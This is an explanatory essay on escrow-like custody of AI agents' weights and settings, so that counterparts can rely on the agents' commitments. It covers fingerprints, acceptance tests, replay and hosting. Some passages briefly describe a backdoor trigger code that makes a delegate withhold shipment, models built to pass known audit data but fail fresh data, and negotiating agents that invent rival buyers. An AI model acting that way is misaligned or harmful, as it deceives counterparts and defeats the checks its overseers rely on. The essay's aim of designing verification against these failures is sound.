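# Placing an AI agent's weights and settings with a neutral custodian

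## Why an AI agent's owner might hand it to a custodian

An AI agent is software built around a trained model that acts on someone's behalf by searching, negotiating, placing orders or moving money. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of such agents were already trading million-dollar assets, and listed the difficulty of making credible commitments among the main sources of trouble when agents deal with one another or with people.

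A person, firm or state (the principal) might place the AI agent that acts for it (the delegate) with a third party (the custodian), so that the other side in a dealing (the counterpart) can rely on the delegate staying as the principal declared it to be. The custody agreement would include the counterpart. Nobody appears to have set up the whole arrangement yet. The case for it rests on contract theory and partial precedents, each of which applies only in part.

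A delegate consists of weights and a configuration. The weights are the trained model's learned numbers. The configuration is everything else that shapes what the delegate does: its instructions, tools, memory and data sources, the sampling settings that govern how much chance enters its outputs, and the software that runs it. A principal can alter the delegate's conduct through either. Retraining the weights takes some work, but adding a line to the instructions takes seconds and may be enough. The counterpart sees only messages and deliveries, not the weights or configuration, so it may not learn of quiet retuning (a change the principal makes without telling the counterpart) until the delegate fails to do what it was there to do.

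### A sale that falls through

Suppose a buyer must pay 50 before a seller ships goods that are worth 80 to the buyer and cost the seller 30 to supply. If the sale goes through, the buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 20. The seller acts through an AI delegate, which it has set to ship the goods once the payment arrives.

Now suppose the seller can retune the delegate after payment so that it doesn't ship. The seller would save the 30 and end up with 50 instead of 20, while the buyer would lose 50. A buyer who foresees this won't pay, so both sides lose a trade they wanted. The seller would have been better off without the ability to retune the delegate.

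*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) makes the same point about companies. One of a corporation's legal privileges is the "right" to be sued. A company needs this right to borrow money or sign a contract, even though it looks like a liability once a lawsuit arrives. People need binding promises whenever an agreement leaves one of them a reason to cheat. Enforcing those promises takes an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due.

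Ordinary remedies are often enough for a plain sale of goods. The buyer can sue, and a seller with other customers has a reputation to protect. The two sides can also split the deal into instalments, so that neither ever risks more than a small part of it, or find a third person they both trust and, in Schelling's phrase, "let him hold the stakes". Here, that person would hold the 50 and release it when the goods arrived. Holding money is much simpler than holding an AI agent, so where it works there is little reason to hand over the agent.

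Holding money as security works badly when nobody can observe whether the other side kept its word. Schelling's examples include an employee who agrees not to steal from the stock and a country that agrees to encourage exports "as much as possible". People could easily make similar promises about an AI delegate, such as that it will not use in one negotiation what it learned in another, or that it will treat two customers' orders equally. A custodian who held only money would not know when to release it, but one who held the delegate could at least check that its weights and configuration were the declared ones. Schelling notes that parties may have to express a bargain in terms of something observable, even when that is not what they care about, and a delegate's files could serve this purpose.

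### Delegation as a commitment

Hiring someone else to act can be a way to make a commitment. In Schelling's account, a principal can give its agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and let the other side see both the instructions and how hard they are to change. For example, a messenger might carry an offer with a deadline and already be too far away for the principal to call back. Or a government negotiator might be bound by a statute that the legislature plainly won't reconvene in time to amend.

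Schelling also describes agents who commit their principal because they have interests of their own. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit over an accident claim more convincingly than the motorist can, because the company has a reputation to maintain for the next accident. This kind of commitment is less useful with an AI delegate, because a principal that can rewrite the delegate can also rewrite its stubbornness. The messenger's kind of commitment is still available, but it requires the delegate's instructions to be both fixed and visible to the other party, and they are neither if the delegate runs on the principal's own computers.

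The gains from using delegates can be large when their contracts are visible. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when players act through delegates whose contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto optimal outcome (one where no player can do better without another doing worse) can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegates' game. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that no player would gain by abandoning at any point, even points the players never expect to reach. In the sale, the outcome worth securing is that the buyer pays and the seller ships, and a delegate visibly fixed to ship makes that happen.

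### Instructions that the counterpart cannot see

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) finds that a contract between principal and agent cannot serve as a commitment when outsiders cannot observe it. This result applies to Nash equilibrium outcomes, in which each player's plan is the best reply to the others'. It assumes everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

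In the sale, for example, the buyer cannot see the delegate's instructions, so the buyer's decision cannot depend on them. Whatever the buyer does, the seller therefore does best by telling the delegate not to ship after payment. Announcing that the delegate will ship doesn't help, because a seller who had told it not to ship would make the same announcement.

Katz expected the two conditions to fail in most real agency relationships. When they fail, terms that a principal writes only to share risk with an agent, or to make the agent work, may also commit the principal in dealings with outsiders. This exception helps the buyer less here, because a principal has no reason to write such terms for an AI delegate that draws no wage and bears no financial risk.

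Delegation can still matter when the other side cannot see it. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) found that its benefits depend on whether the principal steers the delegate by incentives or by direct instructions, whether the dealing may repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. Custody would mainly raise that likelihood, by letting the other side see instructions that it otherwise could not.

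*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) describes a bargaining game that shows how much the outcome can depend on the counterpart's beliefs. A proposer makes a low or a high offer, which a responder accepts or refuses. An accepted low offer gives the proposer 5 and the responder 1, while an accepted high offer gives the proposer 1 and the responder 5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept 1 over nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

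Now suppose the responder hires an agent under a contract that rewards either refusing low offers (tough) or accepting any offer (weak). A proposer who can read the contract and sees that it is tough makes a high offer. A proposer who knows only that there is an agent must guess which contract it has. A low offer earns 5 against a weak contract and nothing against a tough one, while a high offer earns 1 against either, so the low offer earns more on average whenever the chance of a weak contract exceeds one in five.

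This game has equilibria in which the responder hires nobody and equilibria in which it hires a tough agent. Koçkesen and Ok argue that hiring is the more reasonable prediction, provided it is cheap enough. A responder would have no reason to pay for an agent only to do worse than it would in person, so the proposer should take the hiring itself as a sign that the contract is tough. By the same reasoning, a seller who pays for a custodian would give the buyer some evidence of good faith even before the buyer checks anything.

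There are two reasons to put little weight on that inference. The first is that the model assumes the responder and its agent cannot revise their contract once play begins. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that such contracts work by prescribing actions that would hurt the player if they had to be carried out, at which point the player and the third party would both gain by replacing the contract. If they can do so without friction, the commitment disappears. A principal that holds its own delegate's files is even less able to commit itself, because it can change the delegate without asking anyone.

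The other reason is how people behave in experiments. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, ran an ultimatum game and found that responders who used an unobserved delegate received a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers. That expectation is roughly the opposite of the inference that Koçkesen and Ok recommend. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which proposers could claim that a third party had decided how to divide the money, and responders could not verify the claim. A significant share of proposers decided for themselves and claimed to have delegated. These are bargaining games between people, so they are only a rough guide to trade through AI agents, but they give a counterpart good reason to want more than the principal's word.

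Schelling argues that communicating a commitment requires communicating evidence that it exists. For example, a person can post a signed cheque but cannot prove over the telephone that the signature is genuine. An owner can provide similar evidence of a commitment by placing an AI agent's weights and settings with a neutral custodian.

### How good the custody has to be

Put the seller's delegate with a custodian, and let q be the probability that the seller nevertheless manages to retune it after payment. Assume the worst about the seller: it always tries, trying costs it nothing, and the buyer gets no refund. The goods then arrive with probability 1 − q, and the buyer should pay when

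80(1 − q) ≥ 50, that is, when q ≤ 0.375.

So this sale can still work even if custody fails more than one time in three. When q is 0.1, the buyer expects to gain 22 and the seller 23, before the custodian's fee, whereas both get nothing without custody.

If a buyer pays a price P in advance for goods worth V to them, the limit becomes q ≤ 1 − P/V. The custody therefore has to be better as P gets closer to V.

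| Advance price for goods worth 80 | Highest q at which the buyer pays |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.625 |
| 50 | 0.375 |
| 64 | 0.20 |
| 76 | 0.05 |

A price of 30 just covers the cost of supply. Once q rises above 0.625, the buyer will pay only less than that, and the only sellers who can afford to accept are those who hope not to ship. Custody need not be perfect, but its quality determines which deals are possible. A custodian good enough for a sale with a wide margin may be useless for one where the buyer expects to make five per cent.

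The chance q that the seller succeeds in retuning the delegate depends on the size of the sale as well as on the custodian. Suppose an attempt costs the seller k. The seller then tries only if 30q is greater than k. If q is 0.5, the expected saving is 15, so a cost of 16 deters the seller and the buyer can safely pay. If every sum in the sale is a thousand times larger but an attempt still costs 16, the expected saving is 15,000. The seller will then certainly try, and can also afford to spend heavily on raising q. A custodian's clean record on small trades is therefore weak evidence that it would prevent tampering in a large one.

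The calculation also shows why the seller would agree to custody. Perfect custody raises its gain from zero to 20, so it would pay any fee below 20 for it. But the seller would do better with imperfect custody. At a fixed price of 50, its expected gain is 20 + 30q as long as the buyer still pays, rising to 31.25 at the threshold and dropping to zero beyond it. A seller choosing the custodian alone would look for one just reliable enough to keep the buyer paying, so the buyer has reason to insist on a say in the choice.

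### When the counterpart cannot judge the custodian

This assumes that the buyer knows q, but the seller may know much better how easily it could get at the delegate. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) models a related problem, in which a principal offers a contract, the other party acts on it, and the principal then either honours the contract or takes a default option. Only the principal knows how tempting that option is. Li proves that every principal earns what it would earn if it were known to have the least commitment power the other party considers possible. The proof relies on the Intuitive Criterion, under which nobody attributes a surprising offer to a type of principal that could only lose by making it.

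In Li's main example, a court will seize a borrower's assets if the borrower defaults. If the investor knows the assets are worth 0.75, the borrower can credibly promise 50 per cent interest and earns 0.25. By Li's formula, a borrower with assets worth 0.24 can credibly promise only 20 per cent and earns 0.16. If the investor can't tell the two borrowers apart, both earn 0.16.

The stronger borrower gains nothing because no arrangement that would reward it can last. Suppose both borrowers promise the same high rate, which only the strong one would pay, and the investor, unsure of repayment, invests cautiously. The strong borrower can then offer a slightly lower rate, at which an investor certain of repayment would invest almost as much. A borrower who plans to default would lose from the smaller investment and gain nothing from the lower rate, since it was never going to pay the interest.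 Only a borrower who would repay has a reason to make the new offer, so the shared rate does not last, and the only contract that remains is one that even the weakest borrower would honour.

In the sale above, this does not apply to custody that the buyer cannot inspect. The seller is paid first, so a seller who plans to retune the delegate cares about the price exactly as much as one who cannot. A price cut therefore doesn't show the buyer whether the seller can retune the delegate, and the buyer has to go by the average. If half of all sellers use custody with q at 0.1 and half with q at 0.6, the average is 0.35 and the buyer still pays 50, so sellers with poor custody benefit from other sellers' good custody.

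Li's result fits much better if the order of the trade is reversed, so that the buyer's delegate promises to pay after delivery. A buyer who plans to retune the delegate and keep the money does not care what price the delegate promised, much like a borrower who plans to default. A custodian that was in fact very hard to defeat might then get the buyer no better terms than the weakest custodian the seller thought possible. The fit is still loose because Li models a hidden temptation to break a contract, not hidden instructions to a delegate. The difficulty of defeating the custodian would have to play the part of the borrower's assets.

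Li concludes that disclosure before contracting helps only if it improves the worst case. With credit ratings, each borrower gets terms that suit the weakest borrower in its rating band. When the principal performs last in a trade, this favours a minimum standard that outsiders can verify over private assurances about how secure a particular custodian is.

Li also cites Bagwell's 1995 finding that when one player moves first and the other sees that move with even slight noise, the commitment can lose all its value. In Bagwell's setting, the first mover can choose any move. This suggests that a custodian should hold the delegate fixed as well as report on it, since a slightly unreliable report on a delegate that the seller can still alter may be worth very little.

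### What the custodian has to do

The custodian has to verify that the files it receives are the agent the owner described, a task for which software escrow offers a partial precedent. It then has to stop anyone, including the owner, from altering them, which may require the custodian to run the agent rather than store a copy. Over a long agreement, it will also have to allow updates that both sides accept and refuse all others. It has to give the other party evidence of all this that doesn't depend on the owner's word. When the agreement ends, it must return the agent or shut it down. Throughout, others will have reasons to make the custodian fail. The owner might offer it a secret side contract, a government might order it to hand over the agent, and a thief might want the weights. The agreement also has to limit what the custodian will enforce, because custody could bind an agent to carry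 out a threat as firmly as to keep a promise.

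## What is deposited and how the custodian checks it

Software escrow is the closest established practice to custody of an AI delegate. A business that licenses a program usually gets only the object code, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read or change. The supplier keeps the source code, which programmers need for repairs. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the business may be left with a program that nobody can fix. To prevent this, the supplier places a copy of the source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the business if the supplier fails.

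### How software escrow works

The supplier, the customer and the escrow agent sign the agreement. Under the standard British forms described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the supplier then has 30 days to make the deposit. The deposit should contain the source code and whatever someone unfamiliar with it would need to turn it into a working program, such as build instructions and a list of the other software it depends on.

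The supplier also has to keep the deposit current. SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2000), a legal article on negotiating these agreements, suggests that cautious customers have the custodian hold the previous version as well as the latest, in case the latest contains errors. Escode, an escrow company, says in its guide *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) that modern services automatically copy changes from the supplier's code repository every day.

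How thoroughly the custodian checks the deposit depends on what the customer pays for. *Escrow verification services*, published by the storage company Iron Mountain before it sold its escrow business, lists five tests.

| Test | What the escrow agent does |
|---|---|
| File list | Confirms that the files are readable and free of viruses, and that it holds any decryption keys |
| Inventory and analysis | Looks for build instructions and lists the compilers, libraries and hardware that a rebuild would need |
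| Compilation | Recreates the supplier's development environment and compiles the source code |
| Binary comparison | Compares the compiled program with the one running at the customer's site |
| Full usability | Replicates the customer's working environment and runs test scripts |

Escode's *Independent Build Verification* describes a current version of the compilation test, in which the custodian's staff set up a new environment, rebuild the program there and record every fix they make. All the contracting parties get the report. Escode charges between £1,500 and more than £15,000 for verification, on top of £1,400 to £1,850 a year for storage and administration.

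The escrow agent releases the code when an agreed event occurs, typically the supplier's insolvency, the end of support or a serious breach that the supplier fails to fix. In *Contract Corner*, a lawyer's guide to these clauses, Pillion says the parties often argue most over these events, because suppliers want a short list and customers a long one. If the parties disagree about whether an event has occurred, the escrow agent doesn't usually decide. In Iron Mountain's *The Case for Technology Escrow*, a manager explained that the company generally waited for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge.

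### How many deposits turn out to be incomplete

The available figures come from Iron Mountain, a company that sold verification. *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reports that 66 per cent of deposits were incomplete and 92 per cent needed more input from programmers. The company's undated *Escrow verification services FAQ* repeats the 92 per cent figure but puts incomplete deposits at over 76 per cent, and adds that 38 per cent of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions. A directory profile of Iron Mountain cites unnamed studies for a range of 80 to 90 per cent.

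These numbers were advertising, and they are inconsistent. Iron Mountain verified only about half of its deposits, and the other half may have been better or worse. "Incomplete" could mean anything from a missing manual to a useless archive. The 92 per cent is more informative, because a customer needs the deposit when the supplier's programmers are no longer there to help.

Releases are rare, so they provide little evidence to compare with the vendor's figures. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, cites that rarity as one reason to doubt that customers need escrow at all. Still, honest suppliers can make bad deposits by accident. Their programmers already have the right tools installed, so they see no problem on their own machines when they leave a tool out of the deposit.

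Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?*, a vendor's guide, warns that an AI deposit can pass every file check and still not work, for example because some of the weights are missing or because a workflow relies on features of an outside platform. Before any counterpart relies on the delegate, the custodian should therefore start it from the deposited files alone, on machines the principal has never touched.

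### Why a delegate needs different terms

A counterpart wants proof that the delegate has not changed, whereas software escrow protects a customer by handing over the code if the supplier disappears. The counterpart does not need the weights and should never receive them. A buyer with a copy of the seller's delegate could bargain against it a thousand times in private, find the opening that got the lowest price, and use it in the real negotiation.

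Some features that make software escrow useful would defeat the purpose of custody. Daily automatic copying keeps an escrow deposit current, but here it would also copy unannounced retuning into the deposit. Under an escrow agreement, the supplier may be in breach if it doesn't update the deposit, whereas a custody agreement has to keep the deposit unchanged until both sides approve a new version.

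The custodian must also allow for deliberate cheating. Escrow customers sometimes guard against it too, and the SCL article suggests asking the supplier to warrant that the code contains no "time bomb" that would disable it. But most escrow checks are meant to find things the supplier forgot. The principal of a delegate may gain from a deposit that looks complete but behaves badly, so the custodian can't rely on the principal's help the way an escrow agent can rely on the supplier's.

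### What the deposit has to contain

Commercial AI escrow already covers much of what makes up a delegate. Codekeeper's list includes weights, system prompts, agent definitions, tool definitions and deployment settings. It also includes training data, which a customer might need to rebuild or improve the system. A custodian that only has to keep a delegate unchanged does not need the training data, and leaving it out means there is less to steal.

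| Part of the deposit | What it is | How a change could alter the delegate's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's learned numbers | Further training could teach it to bluff, or to withhold large shipments |
| Tokenizer | The table that converts text into numbered pieces and back | Swapping two entries could make a choice of "accept" come out as "reject" |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits used for each weight | Coarser rounding can tip a close decision |
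| Serving software | The program that loads the weights and passes text in and out | It could add a small file of adjustments to the weights, drop the start of a long conversation, or send some requests to another model |
| Instructions | The standing text that tells the delegate what to do | One added line could cancel a promise |
| Tools | The delegate's means of acting, such as a payment or shipping system | Without a working shipping tool, the delegate can promise goods but not send them |
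| Memory | Notes from earlier dealings | A note that this buyer always gives in could harden its demands |
| Data sources | Outside information such as prices and stock levels | A false "out of stock" entry could stop a shipment |
| Sampling settings | The controls on how much chance enters the output | More randomness makes unlikely choices more common |

Changing a single sampling setting can matter as much as a bad custodian. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score z and picks that piece with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature setting. Suppose the seller's delegate has been paid and is choosing between "ship" and "don't ship", and "ship" scores 2 points higher. At a temperature of 0.2, it fails to ship about once in 22,000 deals. At a temperature of 1, it fails 12 per cent of the time. The seller could make that change by editing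 one number, without altering the weights or the instructions.

Many principals cannot deposit the weights, because their delegate sends its requests to a model that another company runs. For such systems, Escode's list includes the access keys to the outside model. The keys may help a customer keep a service going, but they do little for a counterpart, because the company running the model can still change or withdraw it. A full deposit would need that company's agreement as well as the principal's.

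The tools raise a similar problem, because a seller who can't alter the delegate might disconnect it from the warehouse. The delegate would then try to ship as promised and fail. The custody agreement should therefore require the principal to keep the listed tools working, and the custodian should hold the credentials the delegate uses to access them.

### How far a change can move a deal

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which AI agents bargained over the quantity and price of a wholesale order. When the same model played both sides, the buyer received an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. When the companies' flagship models faced one another, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points.

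The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu's prompts gave each agent a patience figure, the share of a deal's value that the agent would keep with each further round of bargaining. Buyers got 40.2 per cent of the gains when their figure was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, and 70.9 per cent when the figures were swapped. The patience figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. However, both agents knew both figures, so a secret change on one side might have a different effect.

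A principal would also have reason to experiment with such a number. In a further test, Liang and Xu assumed a buyer whose true patience was 0.9 and asked which figure it should give its agent. With five of the nine models, the buyer earned more on average when the prompt understated its patience.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of wording by using one model at one temperature. In the study, 253 people wrote instructions for agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but claimed less in each one, while agents with more dominant instructions claimed more. *Agentic Interactions* reports a similar experiment in which outcomes varied with who had written an agent's instructions.

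Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial with real goods, seems to point the other way. In it, 69 of the AI company's employees had Claude agents trade their belongings. For the same item, agents on the stronger of two models got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, where the average price was $20.05. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. Aggressive sellers' items did sell for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher. Taken with Liang and Xu's results, this suggests that a custodian should worry more about changes to the numbers in an agent's settings than about changes to its tone.

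The employees also didn't notice when they had the weaker model. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. If people can't tell from the results which model negotiated for them, a counterpart is unlikely to detect a swap by watching the negotiation.

A principal can also change an agent's conduct by talking to it, without editing any file. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult, keeping the game and the user's preferences the same. User involvement raised the agent's payout by 13.7 per cent on average and roughly doubled the rate at which agents misbehaved toward the other side, for instance by inventing rival buyers to hurry it along.

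When the user sent only a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain in payout disappeared but the misbehaviour remained. If a custodian tests the delegate alone but then lets the principal message it during a negotiation, the test won't cover how the two behave together. The agreement must therefore state what the principal may send to the delegate in custody, and the custodian must test the delegate under the same conditions.

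### Fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. With the widely used SHA-256, the code is 64 characters long. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. The custodian can compute a code for each file in the deposit, list the codes, and compute one more code for the list. The counterpart then needs to keep only that last code. If repeating the process a year later gives the same last code, none of the files have changed.

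Fingerprints also let the counterpart hold the principal to instructions the counterpart can't read. This matters because part of a delegate's instructions has to stay private. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individuals, gives each agent a minimum price it may accept and a memory with an average of 5.3 sensitive facts about its principal. If the buyer in the earlier example could read that the seller would accept 30, it would have no reason to offer 50.

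A plain fingerprint would not keep that number secret. If the buyer knows the wording of the instructions and that the number is a whole number between 1 and 100, it can compute all 100 fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint prevents this. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the two properties it must have: the fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents ("hiding"), and nobody can later pass off different contents under the same fingerprint ("binding").

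The public instructions might state that the delegate ships once it has been paid, while a private line adds an exception for large orders. The custodian must therefore read the private part and confirm that it doesn't contradict the public one. Limiting the private part to a few numerical fields would be safer, because a number such as a minimum price can't cancel a promise to ship.

A custodian could also lose the files, or delete them to save money, and keep reporting the correct fingerprint. A proof of retention guards against this. At intervals, the counterpart or an auditor picks random blocks of the deposit and asks a question that the custodian can answer only if it still has those blocks. If 1 per cent of the blocks are gone, a challenge on 460 random blocks has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 99 per cent, chance of detecting the loss. Smaller losses may go undetected, so these schemes store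 the file with enough redundancy to repair them. The answers need not reveal anything about the weights.

These checks don't show that the files contain a working model. A principal could deposit a file full of zeros, and the custodian could hold it for ten years with a matching fingerprint and a valid proof of retention every month. Fingerprints can also raise false alarms, because saving the same weights in a different file format changes the fingerprint. A fingerprint of the stored files also doesn't show which model produced a particular message, which requires separate cryptographic or hardware proof.

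### Acceptance tests

The custodian has to run the deposit to find out whether it is the delegate the principal described. In an acceptance test, the custodian puts the delegate through practice deals and checks the results against the principal's description. For example, if a seller's delegate is supposed to ship after payment, the custodian would send it simulated payments of different amounts from different buyers and count how often it shipped.

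The rarer the failures that matter to the counterpart, the more tests the custodian needs to run. If a delegate fails to ship once in every 100 deals, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 clean tests are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the custodian needs about 30,000 clean tests. In the earlier sale at a price of 76, the buyer could tolerate a 5 per cent chance of not getting the goods, so about 60 clean tests would be enough if nothing else could go wrong.

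Bargaining style is harder to check than a yes-or-no promise because the custodian has to compare averages. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough for the same set of instructions to win their competition at least 95 per cent of the time. Software agents can feasibly run that many. But the estimate is for picking the best of many agents, and a custodian looking for a small change in a single delegate might need more.

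To check whether the delegate has changed, the custodian has to compare how often it gives particular answers over many runs, because even an unchanged delegate can answer the same prompt differently. At any temperature above zero, chance affects each word. Even at zero, identical runs can differ because computers round the result of each addition. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the total slightly and alter the choice between two words that were nearly tied. Later words depend on that choice, so the conversations then diverge. Even over many runs, a slight change in the delegate may be impossible to distinguish from this random variation.

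A dishonest principal might also prepare the delegate for the test. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who knew the audit data in advance could build a model that scored over 99 per cent on it and under 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography still correctly verified that the model in use was the one that had passed. Their experiments did not involve negotiating agents, but the same weakness would affect any custodian that used a published set of test deals.

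They recommend test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The custodian should therefore take the deposit and record its fingerprint before drawing up the test deals. It should also write new deals for each later test, since the principal may learn the old ones from the results.

Fresh tests still won't catch a delegate that misbehaves only on a signal. Suppose further training has taught the seller's delegate not to ship when an order contains a certain 20-character code. No realistic number of random test deals would include that code. The seller could then trigger the behaviour whenever it could get the code to the delegate. Testing can't rule this out, but the custodian can reduce the risk by controlling which messages, documents and data reach the delegate.

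### Live data and memory

Some parts of an agent have to change for it to be useful. A fingerprint can cover the address of a price feed and the rules for reading it, but not tomorrow's prices. Yet what an agent reads can greatly affect what it does. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested how agents choose between products when the list order, ratings, prices or small promotional nudges change. These changes shifted people's choices by 4 to 9.9 percentage points and agents' choices in some cases by 90 points or more.

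A seller that runs the stock database its delegate consults can stop a shipment by setting the stock to zero, and every fingerprint will still match. The custodian could insist on data sources that the principal doesn't control. Where only the principal has the information, as with its own stock, the custodian could keep a dated copy of everything the delegate read. The copy would give the buyer evidence for a claim afterwards, though it wouldn't prevent the trick.

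Memory is harder to handle because the delegate writes it as it works. The simplest solution is to restore the deposited memory before each new dealing, so that the counterpart always deals with the delegate that the custodian tested. But the delegate then can't learn from earlier dealings, which a principal that wants a long relationship with a supplier may find unacceptable.

The alternative is to let the memory grow and log each addition. Each log entry contains the fingerprint of the previous entry, so nobody can remove or rewrite an old note without changing every later fingerprint. The custodian could use the log to confirm that the memory came from the delegate's dealings and was not written in by the principal. But a principal could still plant notes by arranging sham negotiations with its own delegate, so the custodian would need to know whom the delegate is dealing with. The custodian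 would also have to repeat the acceptance tests periodically, since a year of notes makes the delegate somewhat different from the version that passed.

### Voting machines and slot machines

Voting machines and slot machines are a closer analogy to the counterpart's problem than software escrow is. In both cases, people rely on a machine that someone else owns or operates, and its software is checked against a copy held by a third party.

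In the United States, the federal certification process for voting systems includes a "trusted build". An independent laboratory compiles the source code it has reviewed and records fingerprints of the resulting files. Election officials can then compute the fingerprints of the software on their own machines and compare them with the laboratory's. Because the laboratory builds the program itself, the manufacturer can't show it one version of the source code and ship a program made from another. A custodian can't build an AI agent's weights itself in the same way, because it could not practically repeat the expensive training that produced them, so it has to take the weights as they are and judge them by testing.

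A voting machine is also easier to test than a negotiating agent. It should give the same totals every time for the same ballots. Where there are paper ballots, officials who suspect the software can count them by hand, but there is no equivalent way to check the result of a negotiation.

Slot machines are a better match in one respect, because they also involve chance. Regulators such as Nevada's approve a game's program before a casino may use it, and their inspectors check machines on the casino floor against the approved version. But a laboratory can calculate a slot machine's odds from its program, while the custodian can only estimate how often a delegate will do something by running it many times.

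The inspector also has the machine in front of them and can read the program directly from its memory. A delegate that stays with its principal may run on a server that the custodian never sees, and the principal could send back the approved fingerprint while running something else. Iron Mountain's binary comparison has the same limit, but it works because the customer whose machine the escrow agent checks wants an honest answer.

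Field checks also depend on the inspectors' honesty. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, an employee of Nevada's gaming regulator, used his position to rig slot machines so that they paid out after a particular sequence of coins. A custodian's inspectors would have similar opportunities, which is a reason to have a second organisation repeat the fingerprint checks and some of the acceptance tests.

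## Keeping a copy, running the agent, or splitting control

Once the custodian has checked the deposit, it can store the files and compare them with the delegate that the principal runs. Alternatively, it can run the delegate itself (hosting), or several parties can share control so that none of them can change or run the delegate alone (split control). Comparing the files lets the counterpart find out afterwards if the principal has quietly retuned the delegate, while hosting and split control prevent the principal from doing so.

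### Storing a reference copy

The arrangement with the least overhead keeps the working delegate on the principal's computers and a reference copy with the custodian. The custodian is not involved when the delegate makes an offer or ships goods, so custody adds no delay and almost no computing. The custodian also learns nothing about the negotiation unless someone asks for a check.

Comparing the files is simple. A signing format from OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, lists the fingerprints of a model's weights, configuration files and tokenizer and puts one digital signature over the list. But a match shows only which files were on the machine at the time of the check. Suppose the seller from the earlier example swaps in a retuned delegate for one hour and then restores the approved one. A custodian that checks once a day at a random time has a 1 in 24 chance of catching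 the swap. The seller saves 30 by not shipping, so the penalty would have to exceed 720 to deter the swap, even though the sale price is only 50.

The custodian can do better by replaying the deal. It gives the reference copy everything the deployed delegate read and checks whether the copy does the same thing. If the copy ships the goods in 999 of 1,000 replays and the deployed delegate didn't ship, retuning is the likely explanation. If replays reliably exposed retuning, a penalty just above 30 would be enough. A reference copy therefore works well alongside money held as security, because whoever holds the money can use the replay to decide when to release it.

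A replay is reliable only if the record behind it is accurate. The buyer has its own copy of the messages, but only the seller has the delegate's stock data and tool results, so the seller could add a false "out of stock" entry afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy for a related problem, in which one state wants to know what another is computing in its data centres. Devices on every cable into and out of the building would fingerprint all the traffic as it passes, so the operator couldn't rewrite the record later. An auditor would then ask for the data behind some of the fingerprints. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

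Random checks work well against an operator that cheats often, but they would probably miss a seller that cheats once, in its largest deal of the year. The custodian should therefore replay every deal that the counterpart disputes.

A reference copy doesn't prevent retuning. It can only deter a principal that has something to lose if the custodian finds out, so it would not deter a firm about to close or a state that no court can fine.

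### Running the delegate

With hosting, the delegate runs on the custodian's machines, and the principal has no login. The principal can communicate with the delegate only through an agreed channel, which it might use to send stock levels and a minimum price and to receive reports.

In the sale, the custodian receives notice of the buyer's payment, logs it and passes it to the delegate. The delegate then orders the shipment through the warehouse system, using a password that only the custodian holds. The custodian signs the order and sends a copy to both sides. The seller can't add a line to the instructions at any point. Hosting thus prevents the principal from changing the weights, instructions, sampling settings or memory. It doesn't prevent the principal from sending false data through the channel, although the log may reveal this later.

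Going through the custodian's machines usually adds little time compared with the time the model takes to run. The principal has to pay for those machines and gives up some privacy, because a custodian that runs the delegate can read the seller's minimum price and every message in the negotiation.

The custodian could also retune the delegate. The two sides could rely less on trusting the custodian if the hardware reported which software was running, as in a design from the chip company NVIDIA, or if each output came with a mathematical proof of which model produced it. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the main vendors' model interfaces did not offer the hardware reports, and according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

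### Hosting that already exists

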